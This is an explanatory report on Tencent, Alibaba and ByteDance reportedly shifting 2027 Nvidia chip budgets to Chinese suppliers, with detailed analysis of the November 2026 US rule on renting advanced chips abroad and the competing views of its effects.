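# Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance: the reported shift of 2027 AI chip budgets from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers

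## What Reuters reported on 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. Chinese AI developers have generally preferred the American company's processors to domestic ones. Reuters cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Its report, which AsiaOne published in full as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), linked the change to a US rule in force since 19 November that requires large data centres abroad to have a licence to provide substantial computing power to Chinese customers.

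The budgets pay for chips and related hardware that the companies buy, and for computing that they rent in someone else's data centre. Reuters does not always make clear which of the two a figure covers.

### The companies and what they need chips for

Tencent runs WeChat, the messaging and payments app, and develops the Hunyuan (Hy) family of AI models. It released the latest, Hy4, in November. According to 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公佈* (2026), the company's third-quarter results, more than ten million people a day use WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, and together they use over 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes).

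Alibaba began in online shopping and now also sells cloud computing. Ganglani (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that its AI and cloud revenue rose 53% in the third quarter to 61.0 billion yuan ($9.1 billion). Alibaba trains the Qwen models and owns a chip designer, T-Head. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has an AI assistant called Doubao. According to a headline linked from 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), Doubao's office version has more than eight million daily users.

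All of this runs on AI accelerators, also called AI chips. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers repeatedly. Most of these steps don't depend on one another, so an accelerator can do thousands at a time, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips are both accelerators.

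Companies use accelerators to train AI models and to run them. During training, thousands of linked chips adjust the model's parameters for weeks or months, exchanging results as they go, so one slow part can hold up the rest. Running a finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, is easier to divide up because separate groups of chips can serve separate users.

Tencent's executives relied on this distinction when analysts asked about the US rule on 18 November. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said he saw no impact on the cloud business because it was "primarily running inference", and that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could handle that work. Martin Lau, the president, conceded that the next Hunyuan model would take longer to train. A company could therefore move its inference spending to Chinese chips easily and still struggle to move its training.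 Reuters did not report how the redirected money would be split between inference and training.

### Why Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad

The US and Chinese governments have both made it hard to run Nvidia's chips inside China. US export controls keep the most advanced ones out of the mainland. In August 2025, Chinese regulators asked local firms to halt new orders of Nvidia AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*. Later that year The Information, a technology news site, reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese firm.

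In September 2025 four sources told Reuters, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025), that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products despite the pressure, because the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough chips. Three other sources, who worked in engineering at Chinese technology firms, said Nvidia's chips also performed better.

Chinese companies could get round both obstacles by renting chips overseas. The chips sit in Malaysia or Indonesia and the Chinese company sends its data and programs over a network, so nobody ships a restricted processor to China. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were stepping up language-model training in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could legally use Nvidia hardware, according to a post by the data provider MacroMicro that appears in IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*.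 Reuters calls such rental "a crucial workaround" for developers of cutting-edge models. It also reported in late November that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen its major release cycles from six months to more than a year.

In early October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent would rent 100,000 advanced chips in data centres that the American company Oracle runs outside China, in a deal worth $7 billion (Dina, 2026, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*). On 4 November, the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled the deal after pressure from the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*). The US Commerce Department released its rule twelve days later. Tencent therefore had reason to rethink its 2027 plans before the rule was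 released, and the Reuters account may slightly overstate the rule's influence by putting it at the centre.

The companies were also still seeking to rent computing power. The day before the Reuters story, EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) described deals between Nscale, a British cloud provider, and Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese firms. Tencent's part involves about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. The deals are at different stages, and Nscale faces review under the new rule.

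### The claims and their sources

Reuters said how many sources it had for almost every claim, and some claims had more than others. The table is based on the version of the article that AsiaOne republished.

| Company | Claim | Sources | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Part of the 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and computing services is going to domestic alternatives | Four | Under way, amounts undecided |
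| Tencent | As much as half of the budget for renting and buying Nvidia chips and related hardware could move | Two | Under consideration |
| Tencent | Most of that spending would move if the company lost Nvidia chips altogether | Two | Conditional |
| Tencent | The original plan was to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 | One | Earlier plan |
| Tencent | Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs, may get more of the money | Two | Possible |
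| Tencent | Huawei will remain its largest domestic chip supplier | One | Expectation |
| Alibaba | Planned overseas spending on Nvidia chips and related hardware exceeds Tencent's | Two | Earlier plan, no figure |
| Alibaba | Part of the budget is going to domestic chips | Two | Under way, no figure |
| Alibaba | Spending on T-Head will rise | Two | Plan |
| ByteDance | It is making a similar shift | Two | Under way, no figure |
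| ByteDance | Spending on its own chips will rise, while purchases from Huawei and Cambricon continue | Two | Plan |

The Tencent figures do not establish that 15 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion, will go to Chinese chipmakers. That sum is half of 30 billion, but "as much as half" is an upper limit and "at least 30 billion" a lower one, so multiplying them gives neither a maximum nor a minimum. The two figures may also cover different spending. The half applies to everything Tencent meant to spend on renting and buying Nvidia chips, including related hardware, while the 30 billion is for "Nvidia chips", and Reuters does not specify whether that includes rent. If it does not, the budget under review is larger than the 30 billion figure. The 30 billion figure also comes from only one person.

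For Alibaba, Reuters gives no amount and reports only overseas spending greater than Tencent's. That could mean more than 30 billion yuan, but the comparison may be with Tencent's overseas spending alone, which Reuters does not give. For ByteDance, Reuters gives no budget, share or ranking. This gap matters because ByteDance was the largest Chinese buyer of Nvidia chips in 2025 and could well account for the largest part of any shift.

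Reuters opens by describing all three companies as "redirecting" money, but later says Tencent is only considering a move. It keeps the firmer wording for Alibaba and ByteDance, though the sources gave no figures for either. The report as a whole suggests that the companies have begun to rewrite their 2027 plans but have not settled the numbers. The sources said the companies are waiting to see how aggressively Washington will enforce the rule. Until US officials start deciding on licences, the companies cannot know how much Nvidia computing they will be able to rent. Reuters did not report any signed orders with Chinese chipmakers, and its sources doubted that the shift would be easy because Chinese production cannot keep pace with demand.

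### What public statements support

Tencent and Alibaba held earnings calls in the week the rule took effect, so outsiders can check part of the story against what executives said on the record.

The best support comes from Tencent. Two weeks before the Reuters story, Mitchell, a senior executive, told analysts that the company was leaving some computing contracts it had already paid for, because of recent changes, and that prepaid money might flow back in some future quarters, according to 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, a Chinese blogger's notes on the call. The notes do not identify the suppliers or record him promising the money to Chinese chipmakers. Lau came nearer to that when he said that Chinese companies "would actually have to rely on domestic supply chains and domestic chips", but Ganglani presents the remark as a prediction about the long run. There is therefore support on the record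 that Tencent is pulling back from some of its computing commitments, but the public evidence that the money will go to Chinese suppliers is a forecast.

Tencent's accounts neither confirm nor contradict the 30 billion yuan figure. The company reported capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan for the third quarter and 166.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. It defines this as spending mainly on computer equipment, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property. The definition does not list rent for computing, and there is no separate figure for Nvidia. Prepayments for computing appear in the cash flow instead. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent's free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan with prepayments and plus 16.9 billion without them, which implies about 86 billion yuan in advance payments in three months. Compared with these outlays, an annual Nvidia budget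 of 30 billion yuan is plausible and might even be low.

Alibaba's statements also fit the reported direction. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, said on 19 November that the company's progress with domestic computing power was "already ahead of our original expectations" and that T-Head's production would ramp up in 2027 or 2028. He also warned that the rule would affect the next year's products and services. Neither Ganglani nor Reuters quotes him on what Alibaba had planned to spend on Nvidia. Reuters quotes no ByteDance executive in addition to its two anonymous sources.

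A Bloomberg Intelligence survey that Fortune (2026) reported in July also provides some independent evidence that spending was moving toward Chinese suppliers. Chinese executives expected domestic products to take 46% of their accelerator budgets over the following year, up from 30%. The survey does not give separate figures for these three companies, and it predates the rule.

### Silence, repetition and later reporting

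Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment. None of the four had commented by that evening, when the Chinese news site ifeng updated its version of the story, *消息称腾讯、阿里和字节将部分英伟达预算转向国产芯片* (宋, 2026). None appears to have confirmed or denied the report by 6 December.

The companies' silence is at most weak evidence in the story's favour. ByteDance sometimes contests reports about its chips, so it might have rebutted a badly wrong story. Chen wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that ByteDance had denied a report by the business outlet Caijing that it had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan's worth of chips and sold some to Tencent and Alibaba. But the same three companies also left Reuters' questions about their appetite for Nvidia chips unanswered in September 2025, so silence seems to be a common response.

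Within two days several other outlets had repeated the claims, among them TechNode in *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026), but these versions go back to the same four people and add no further evidence. Some also present the claims as firmer than Reuters did. EconoTimes' *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026) attributes the 30 billion yuan figure to "the people", although Reuters had one source for it, and 宋 gives it as money for buying chips, with no separate attribution. Radar Digital's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift to Chinese chips* (2026) runs under a headline that has the companies redirecting "billions", a word Reuters qualified with "potentially". Radar Digital also converts 30 billion yuan to $4.2 billion, while the exchange rate in Ganglani's article gives about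 $4.5 billion.

Radar Digital adds two items from other newsrooms. One is an industry estimate, from the Chinese newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*, that ByteDance's own chips could meet nearly half of its demand in 2027. If that is roughly right, the "similar shift" is large.

The other is The Information's reported finding that Chinese companies had ordered more than 10 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for professional desktop computers that complies with current US export rules. In preliminary tests, ByteDance and others found that large numbers of linked cards could train smaller models. At an estimated $11,000 each, 10 million cards would cost $110 billion, more than twenty times the Tencent figure, and Nvidia plans to make only 6 million over two years. An order count so far above planned output is doubtful, and it reached Radar Digital third-hand, through a Korean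 newspaper. Still, if even a small fraction of those orders is real, some of the money that Chinese companies stop spending on Nvidia's data-centre chips in 2027 could go to its desktop cards instead.

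## The US rule on renting advanced chips abroad

Until November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia could legally rent Tencent the same Nvidia chips that required a US licence to ship to Tencent in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, closed most of that gap with an interim final rule, which is binding immediately, though the agency takes comments afterwards and may revise it. How much rented computing Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance lose in 2027 depends on the rule's details.

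### Why renting was legal

Export controls traditionally apply to things that leave a country, such as goods, software and technical information, but rented chips stay where they are. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network did not fall under the US Export Administration Regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreigners' use of software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

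BIS was much stricter about who could own the chips than about who could rent them. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company takes delivery in another country. BIS restated this in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy restricted Nvidia chips without a licence, but a Singaporean company could buy them and rent them to Alibaba.

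The Biden administration tried to put most of the trade under a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally repeals most of it. Also in May, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. That warning could deter an overseas data centre from replacing its Nvidia chips with Chinese ones to keep a Chinese customer. Money that moves to Chinese chips will probably go into data centres in China.

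### How the rule came about

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. The rule lists uses that concern the government, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Both documents call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires it.

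According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS now has to interpret and license under a rule it did not draft, so its past practice is a weaker guide than usual to how it will apply this one.

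The rule came out during a scandal at Nvidia. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys from Nvidia. The *New York Times* had reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so it was probably coming anyway, though the scandal may help to explain its timing.

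### Which rentals need a licence

The main provision, a new section of the export regulations (15 C.F.R. § 744.24), controls chips according to what the data centre will do with them. Under the rule's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule does not make computing over a network an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says it does. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position without entirely overturning it.

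Whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country must apply for the licence, rather than the Chinese customer. The applicant could be Nvidia, a server maker, a distributor or the data centre's owner.

These suppliers need a licence only if they have "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, of how the data centre will use the chips. In US export law, that includes being aware that a particular use is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions about a Malaysian buyer's tenants. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries (companies that manufacture other firms' designs) to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control.

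The rule identifies Chinese customers with the same test BIS has applied to chip buyers since 2023. It covers a customer if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which for this purpose includes mainland China and Hong Kong. Because the test uses headquarters rather than place of incorporation, it covers Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance even though their holding companies are registered in the Cayman Islands. It also covers their subsidiaries in Singapore. The companies can't avoid the rule by renting through a reseller, because it applies to indirect access too.

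Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for European customers, loses those customers and signs Tencent instead. BIS treats the new contract as an in-country transfer, even though no chips move, because US export law defines that term to include a change in an item's end use. The owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even to a holder of the chips who took no part in the original sale.

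A foreign-made product with only a minor share of controlled US parts can be exempt from the export rules. The same lawyers point out that this exemption does not apply to this control, so a supplier who knows of the prohibited use has to consider the American chips inside a finished server.

The clearest exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or posts a person sees. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples, and reasons that their recommendations do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could cover a good deal of computing for ByteDance and Alibaba, since TikTok's video feed and Alibaba's shopping sites both depend on such systems. But a cluster that ranks videos can also train or run a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would need a way to know which its customer is doing.

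### Working out the threshold

A "significant volume" means chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. BIS introduced this measure of a chip's power in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. Chips can generally work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts different formats on roughly the same scale. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

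Manufacturers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation. TPP uses the lower "dense" speed, which makes no such assumption. For Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, the dense speed is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Newer chips reach the limit much sooner. Nvidia rates the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked processors, at 1,080,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, or 15,000 trillion for each processor. Multiplying by four gives a TPP of 60,000 per processor.

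| Hardware | Dense operations per second, in trillions | Number length | TPP | Quantity at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one chip | 1,979 | 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| GB300, one processor | 15,000 | 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 processors |
| GB300 NVL72, one rack | 1,080,000 | 4 bits | 4,320,000 | 2.8 racks |

A data centre can therefore rent a Chinese company at most two full GB300 racks without a licence. This limit is based on the processor's 4-bit speed because that gives a higher TPP than its 8-bit speed. The 8-bit TPP, about 40,000, would raise the limit to some 300 processors, or a little over four racks.

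These quantities are small compared with those in the contracts. The 6,000 GB300 chips in Tencent's deal with Nscale are about 30 times the threshold. The 100,000 chips in its cancelled Oracle deal would have been about 130 times the threshold even if all had been H100s.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, but not how much it computes over a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months to train its V3 model in 2024. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so that cluster would be 2.7 times the limit. A cluster just under the limit could supply the same number of chip-hours in about five months. A small developer could therefore still do useful work abroad without a licence, but Tencent could hardly train its next large model that way.

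Nvidia had already imposed a looser limit of its own. A week before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, that quota would leave up to 4,900 for Chinese customers, whereas the November rule allows 757 without a licence.

Splitting a contract between buildings is the obvious way around the threshold, and BIS has partly anticipated it. The rule adds together the computing in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten independent sites with 700 H100s each would all stay below the limit, but if they were joined into one service, their combined computing would be about nine times the limit.

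This should make the rule harder to avoid for training than for inference, because training needs one closely linked cluster. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule doesn't exempt inference, though. BIS refers to "training or running" advanced models, and a large service that shifts users' requests between sites as demand changes could well count as linked.

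It is less clear whether BIS will count the use of several Chinese customers in the same data centre separately or together. Its introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If each customer has its own allowance, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese start-ups. If their use is counted together, it could rent that many to only one of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from the rest, advice that fits the second reading better.

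### The five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers buyers in these countries more likely than most to divert chips to someone else. The Commerce Secretary can add to the list. Exporters already needed licences for many other destinations, including much of the Middle East.

Companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States do not need this country licence, provided the supplier reports the transaction. They still need the end-use licence if they rent too much computing to a Chinese company. An American cloud provider in Malaysia can therefore bring in new chips for its own work or for a German carmaker, but not to revive something like the Tencent–Oracle contract. For new shipments, the two requirements combine like this:

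| Data centre | Customer | Country licence | End-use licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | Tencent, above the threshold | No, but the supplier reports it | Yes |
| British company in Indonesia | Tencent, above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | A Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | Alibaba, above the threshold | No | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan | Alibaba, below the threshold | No | No |

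As the third row shows, the country requirement affects more than Chinese demand. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers now needs permission for its next order of Nvidia chips, while an American competitor in the same town does not. A Chinese company hoping to rent below the threshold in Southeast Asia may also find that the operator it would rent from cannot get new chips.

Moving the contract to Japan or Europe would avoid the country licence requirement but not the end-use one, because § 744.24 applies wherever the data centre is. The end-use control is therefore the greater obstacle for the three companies.

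### When the requirements apply

BIS dated its press release 15 November and filed the rule for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. New shipments and new uses have needed licences since then, except for qualifying shipments that were already on their way, which have until 21 December to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The 90-day delay that Inquisitr reported for the whole rule applies only to data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

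The public can comment until 19 January 2027. An operator that wants to continue an existing service above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. Applying by then is not enough, so an operator that applies in December could still be waiting for BIS's decision when the deadline passes.

Under the text, an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", a surprisingly mild penalty. The threat is serious for a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that has already filled its data centre and expects to rent out the same hardware for years. BIS may have other legal means of acting against such an operator, so relying on the mild wording would be risky.

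For the Chinese companies, the deadline falls seven weeks into the budget year, which helps to explain why Reuters' sources gave no settled amounts.

### Licensing policy

BIS will review end-use applications "on a case-by-case basis". In export licensing, that standard is between a presumption of approval and a presumption of denial, so in principle some Chinese rentals could continue. But the same document says the new restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. An official who takes that aim seriously would find it hard to approve a large training cluster for Alibaba. Inference for a shopping assistant might be easier to justify, especially if the operator can show what the chips are used for.

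BIS could model conditional approval of rentals on the conditions it set in January 2026 for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, an independent laboratory must check each shipment, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of those to American customers. Similar checks on remote users would suit rentals. It would also be strange for BIS to refuse every rental of a chip it is prepared to let a Chinese company own, although it could set stricter conditions for rentals.

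The rule could change considerably after the comment period. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing. A higher threshold would return some business to the overseas data centres, and a per-customer allowance would help small Chinese developers more than Tencent. Congress may also act. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that a Senate bill was already pending when the rule came out.

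### The dispute over earlier rentals

The government and the data-centre industry may also disagree about whether past rentals were legal. The rule contains a series of assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable".

The older regulations could be read to cover some rentals. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence when advanced chips are "for" a company headquartered in China. If a Malaysian firm bought 5,000 chips because ByteDance had agreed to rent all of them, someone could argue that the chips were for ByteDance from the start. The firm would reply that it bought and kept the chips itself, and that ByteDance received only computing, which BIS had twice said was outside the regulations. Wiley agrees with the operators in general, saying that before November US export controls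 did not bar data centres from providing this kind of access.

The May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did little to settle the matter. It told "bona fide operators" of data centres that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026), a third law firm, observed that BIS neither defined a bona fide operator nor gave a timetable. BIS ended the guidance by directing readers to its procedure for companies to voluntarily disclose their own possible violations, and an operator could reasonably read that as a warning.

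Whether the government penalises past contracts affects how the industry behaves in 2027. If operators risk penalties only for what they do from now on, they can apply for licences and continue whatever business BIS approves. If the government also pursues old contracts, an application that sets out years of service to ByteDance could become evidence against the applicant. Some operators might then prefer to drop their Chinese customers quietly. Nvidia has already warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, as Morales reported.

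### Enforcement

Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. Chip shipments can be traced through customs records and serial numbers, but the only evidence of a rental may be a contract and network traffic inside a private company. BIS would need to know who ultimately controls each customer, how much computing the customer uses at any moment, and whether nominally separate sites work as one. Operators in other countries hold most of that information, and some would lose their largest customers by handing it over.

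BIS's record on physical shipments is not encouraging either. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This is one firm's estimate, and smuggling is hard to measure, but if it is even roughly right, many chips got past controls that were easier to enforce than those on renting chips abroad.

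The government has strong leverage over companies that need more American chips. AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that banks have put loans for some data centres on hold and that Nvidia has told its partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. None of this required BIS to refuse a licence. Suppliers can decline orders from customers they are unsure about, so while the rule's meaning is uncertain, it may reduce rentals by more than its text requires.

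The US government has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible responses, including import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips and a lower status for the country under US export controls. Malaysia and Singapore sell a lot to the United States, so they may inspect their own data centres before American officials ask them to.

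## Three views of what the shift means

If the US enforces the November rule strictly, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance will lose much of the Nvidia computing they had planned to rent abroad in 2027. American supporters of the controls expect this to slow Chinese AI. Critics, including Nvidia, expect it to give Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to catch up. A third possibility is that Chinese factories can't make many more chips in 2027, however much the companies budget for them, so the companies will have less computing.

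Most of the people who hold these views were discussing the rule or chip sales to China in general, not the budgets in the Reuters report, so applying their arguments to the budgets requires some inference.

### A setback for Chinese AI

The case that the shift is a setback runs roughly as follows:

1. The three companies didn't need a US rule to spend their money on Chinese chips. They still planned to spend a large part of it on Nvidia's, so they presumably expected Nvidia's to do more for the money.
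2. The rule takes away much of that option, so the companies are moving to chips they would not have chosen.
3. Training on those chips takes longer or costs more, so new models come out later.
4. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, so a delay to Chinese models helps the United States.

Republican senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, argued along these lines the day after the Reuters story. He told a hearing on export controls that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "to accelerate their development of the model", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He said this "cannot be tolerated" and described AI as a race that will have a winner. If renting American chips helps Chinese developers build models faster, losing access to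 those chips should slow them down.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, had welcomed the rule on 16 November for similar reasons. He said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Neither his statement nor Scott's opening remarks cover what Chinese companies would buy instead.

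Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, supports tight controls for a somewhat different reason. She told the same hearing that no American she had met would "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us". A delay of six months or a year would serve Scott's aim, because he worries about who gets there first. It would do less to address Warren's concern, because the Chinese military could presumably run a finished model on Chinese chips.

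Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, wants the controls to go further up the supply chain. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he said in July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He spoke before the November rule, and his company competes with Chinese developers. If China can't buy the machines that make advanced chips, its chip designers may be unable to fill extra orders, and the setback could last for years.

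The people closest to the work agree at least about the short run. Industry executives and analysts, whom Reuters did not name, said that relying on Chinese chips could slow model development and that there was no guarantee Chinese technology would narrow the gap with Nvidia. Ganglani reported that Tencent's Martin Lau told analysts the rule "sets everyone back in China". This is better evidence than the senators' remarks, because Lau knows what Tencent's next model needs and had little to gain from telling investors that it would be late. If the rule delays all Chinese developers about equally, as Lau's "everyone" suggests, Tencent loses little ground to Alibaba or ByteDance and falls behind mainly relative to American companies.

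The weakest part of the case is the inference from what the companies planned to buy. They clearly wanted Nvidia's chips, but partly because Chinese suppliers couldn't deliver enough of their own. A company may therefore have planned to buy Nvidia's chips for their availability as well as their quality. Each company also considers only its own costs and benefits. An order from Tencent might help a Chinese chipmaker improve a product that Alibaba and many smaller companies later use, but Tencent has no reason to count that benefit when it compares prices.

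### A stronger Chinese chip industry

Lau does not expect the setback to last. In the long run, he said, US controls would "speed up" the development of China's chip industry, and all Chinese companies would end up relying on domestic chips and suppliers. 财新网 summarised his position as being that the American embargo will slow AI down, but the domestic supply chain will catch up.

These are two separate predictions. Chinese companies could come to rely on domestic chips because the chips have become good, or because the companies can't get anything else. The controls would have failed only in the first case. Lau gave no date for either prediction.

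People who hold this view tend to state the conclusion without much of the reasoning. Filled in, it goes something like this:

1. Designing an advanced chip and the software for it costs about the same whether the designer sells ten thousand or a million, so designers need large orders to earn the money back.
2. While Nvidia's chips are available, most Chinese companies will prefer them, and Chinese designers will struggle to win those orders.
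3. The controls remove Nvidia from the competition, so the biggest buyers in China have to order from Chinese designers.
4. The designers use the income to improve their chips. Meanwhile the buyers' engineers find the faults and rewrite their own software to suit the new hardware.
5. Going back to Nvidia would then mean rewriting that software again, so many customers would stay with Chinese chips even if the US lifted the controls.

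Nvidia's argument is close to this. Its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, and on 1 December he gave a closed-door interview to two House committees. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* that Huang used his opening statement to argue against tighter chip controls. He said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, and that the US must not "make the same mistake we made with 5G". He made a similar case in May 2025, when he valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and said that restrictions had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

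The comparison is with 5G mobile networks, in which Huawei became a leading equipment supplier worldwide, but it is a loose one. The United States had no large maker of 5G equipment to defend, whereas in AI chips it has the market leader. Huawei also sold 5G equipment to many other countries, and Chinese chipmakers can hardly do the same with AI chips while they cannot meet demand at home. The risk Huang describes would therefore come some years from now, after Chinese production outgrows Chinese demand.

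As EconoTimes reports it, Huang's argument is about selling chips to China, but it fits overseas rental better. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia keeps writing software for them, pays an operator that buys from Nvidia, and never takes possession of the hardware. The US can also end the arrangement at any time. Supporters of the November rule would answer that there is little point in keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips unless the US is willing to cut them off at some point, and that the rule does this.

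The US government accepts part of Huang's premise. In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". In his written testimony to the Senate committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang similarly said that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He and the government disagree over whether the "world" should include China. Huang did not repeat the warnings about Huawei and 5G in that testimony. He said instead that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, and that Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government chose.

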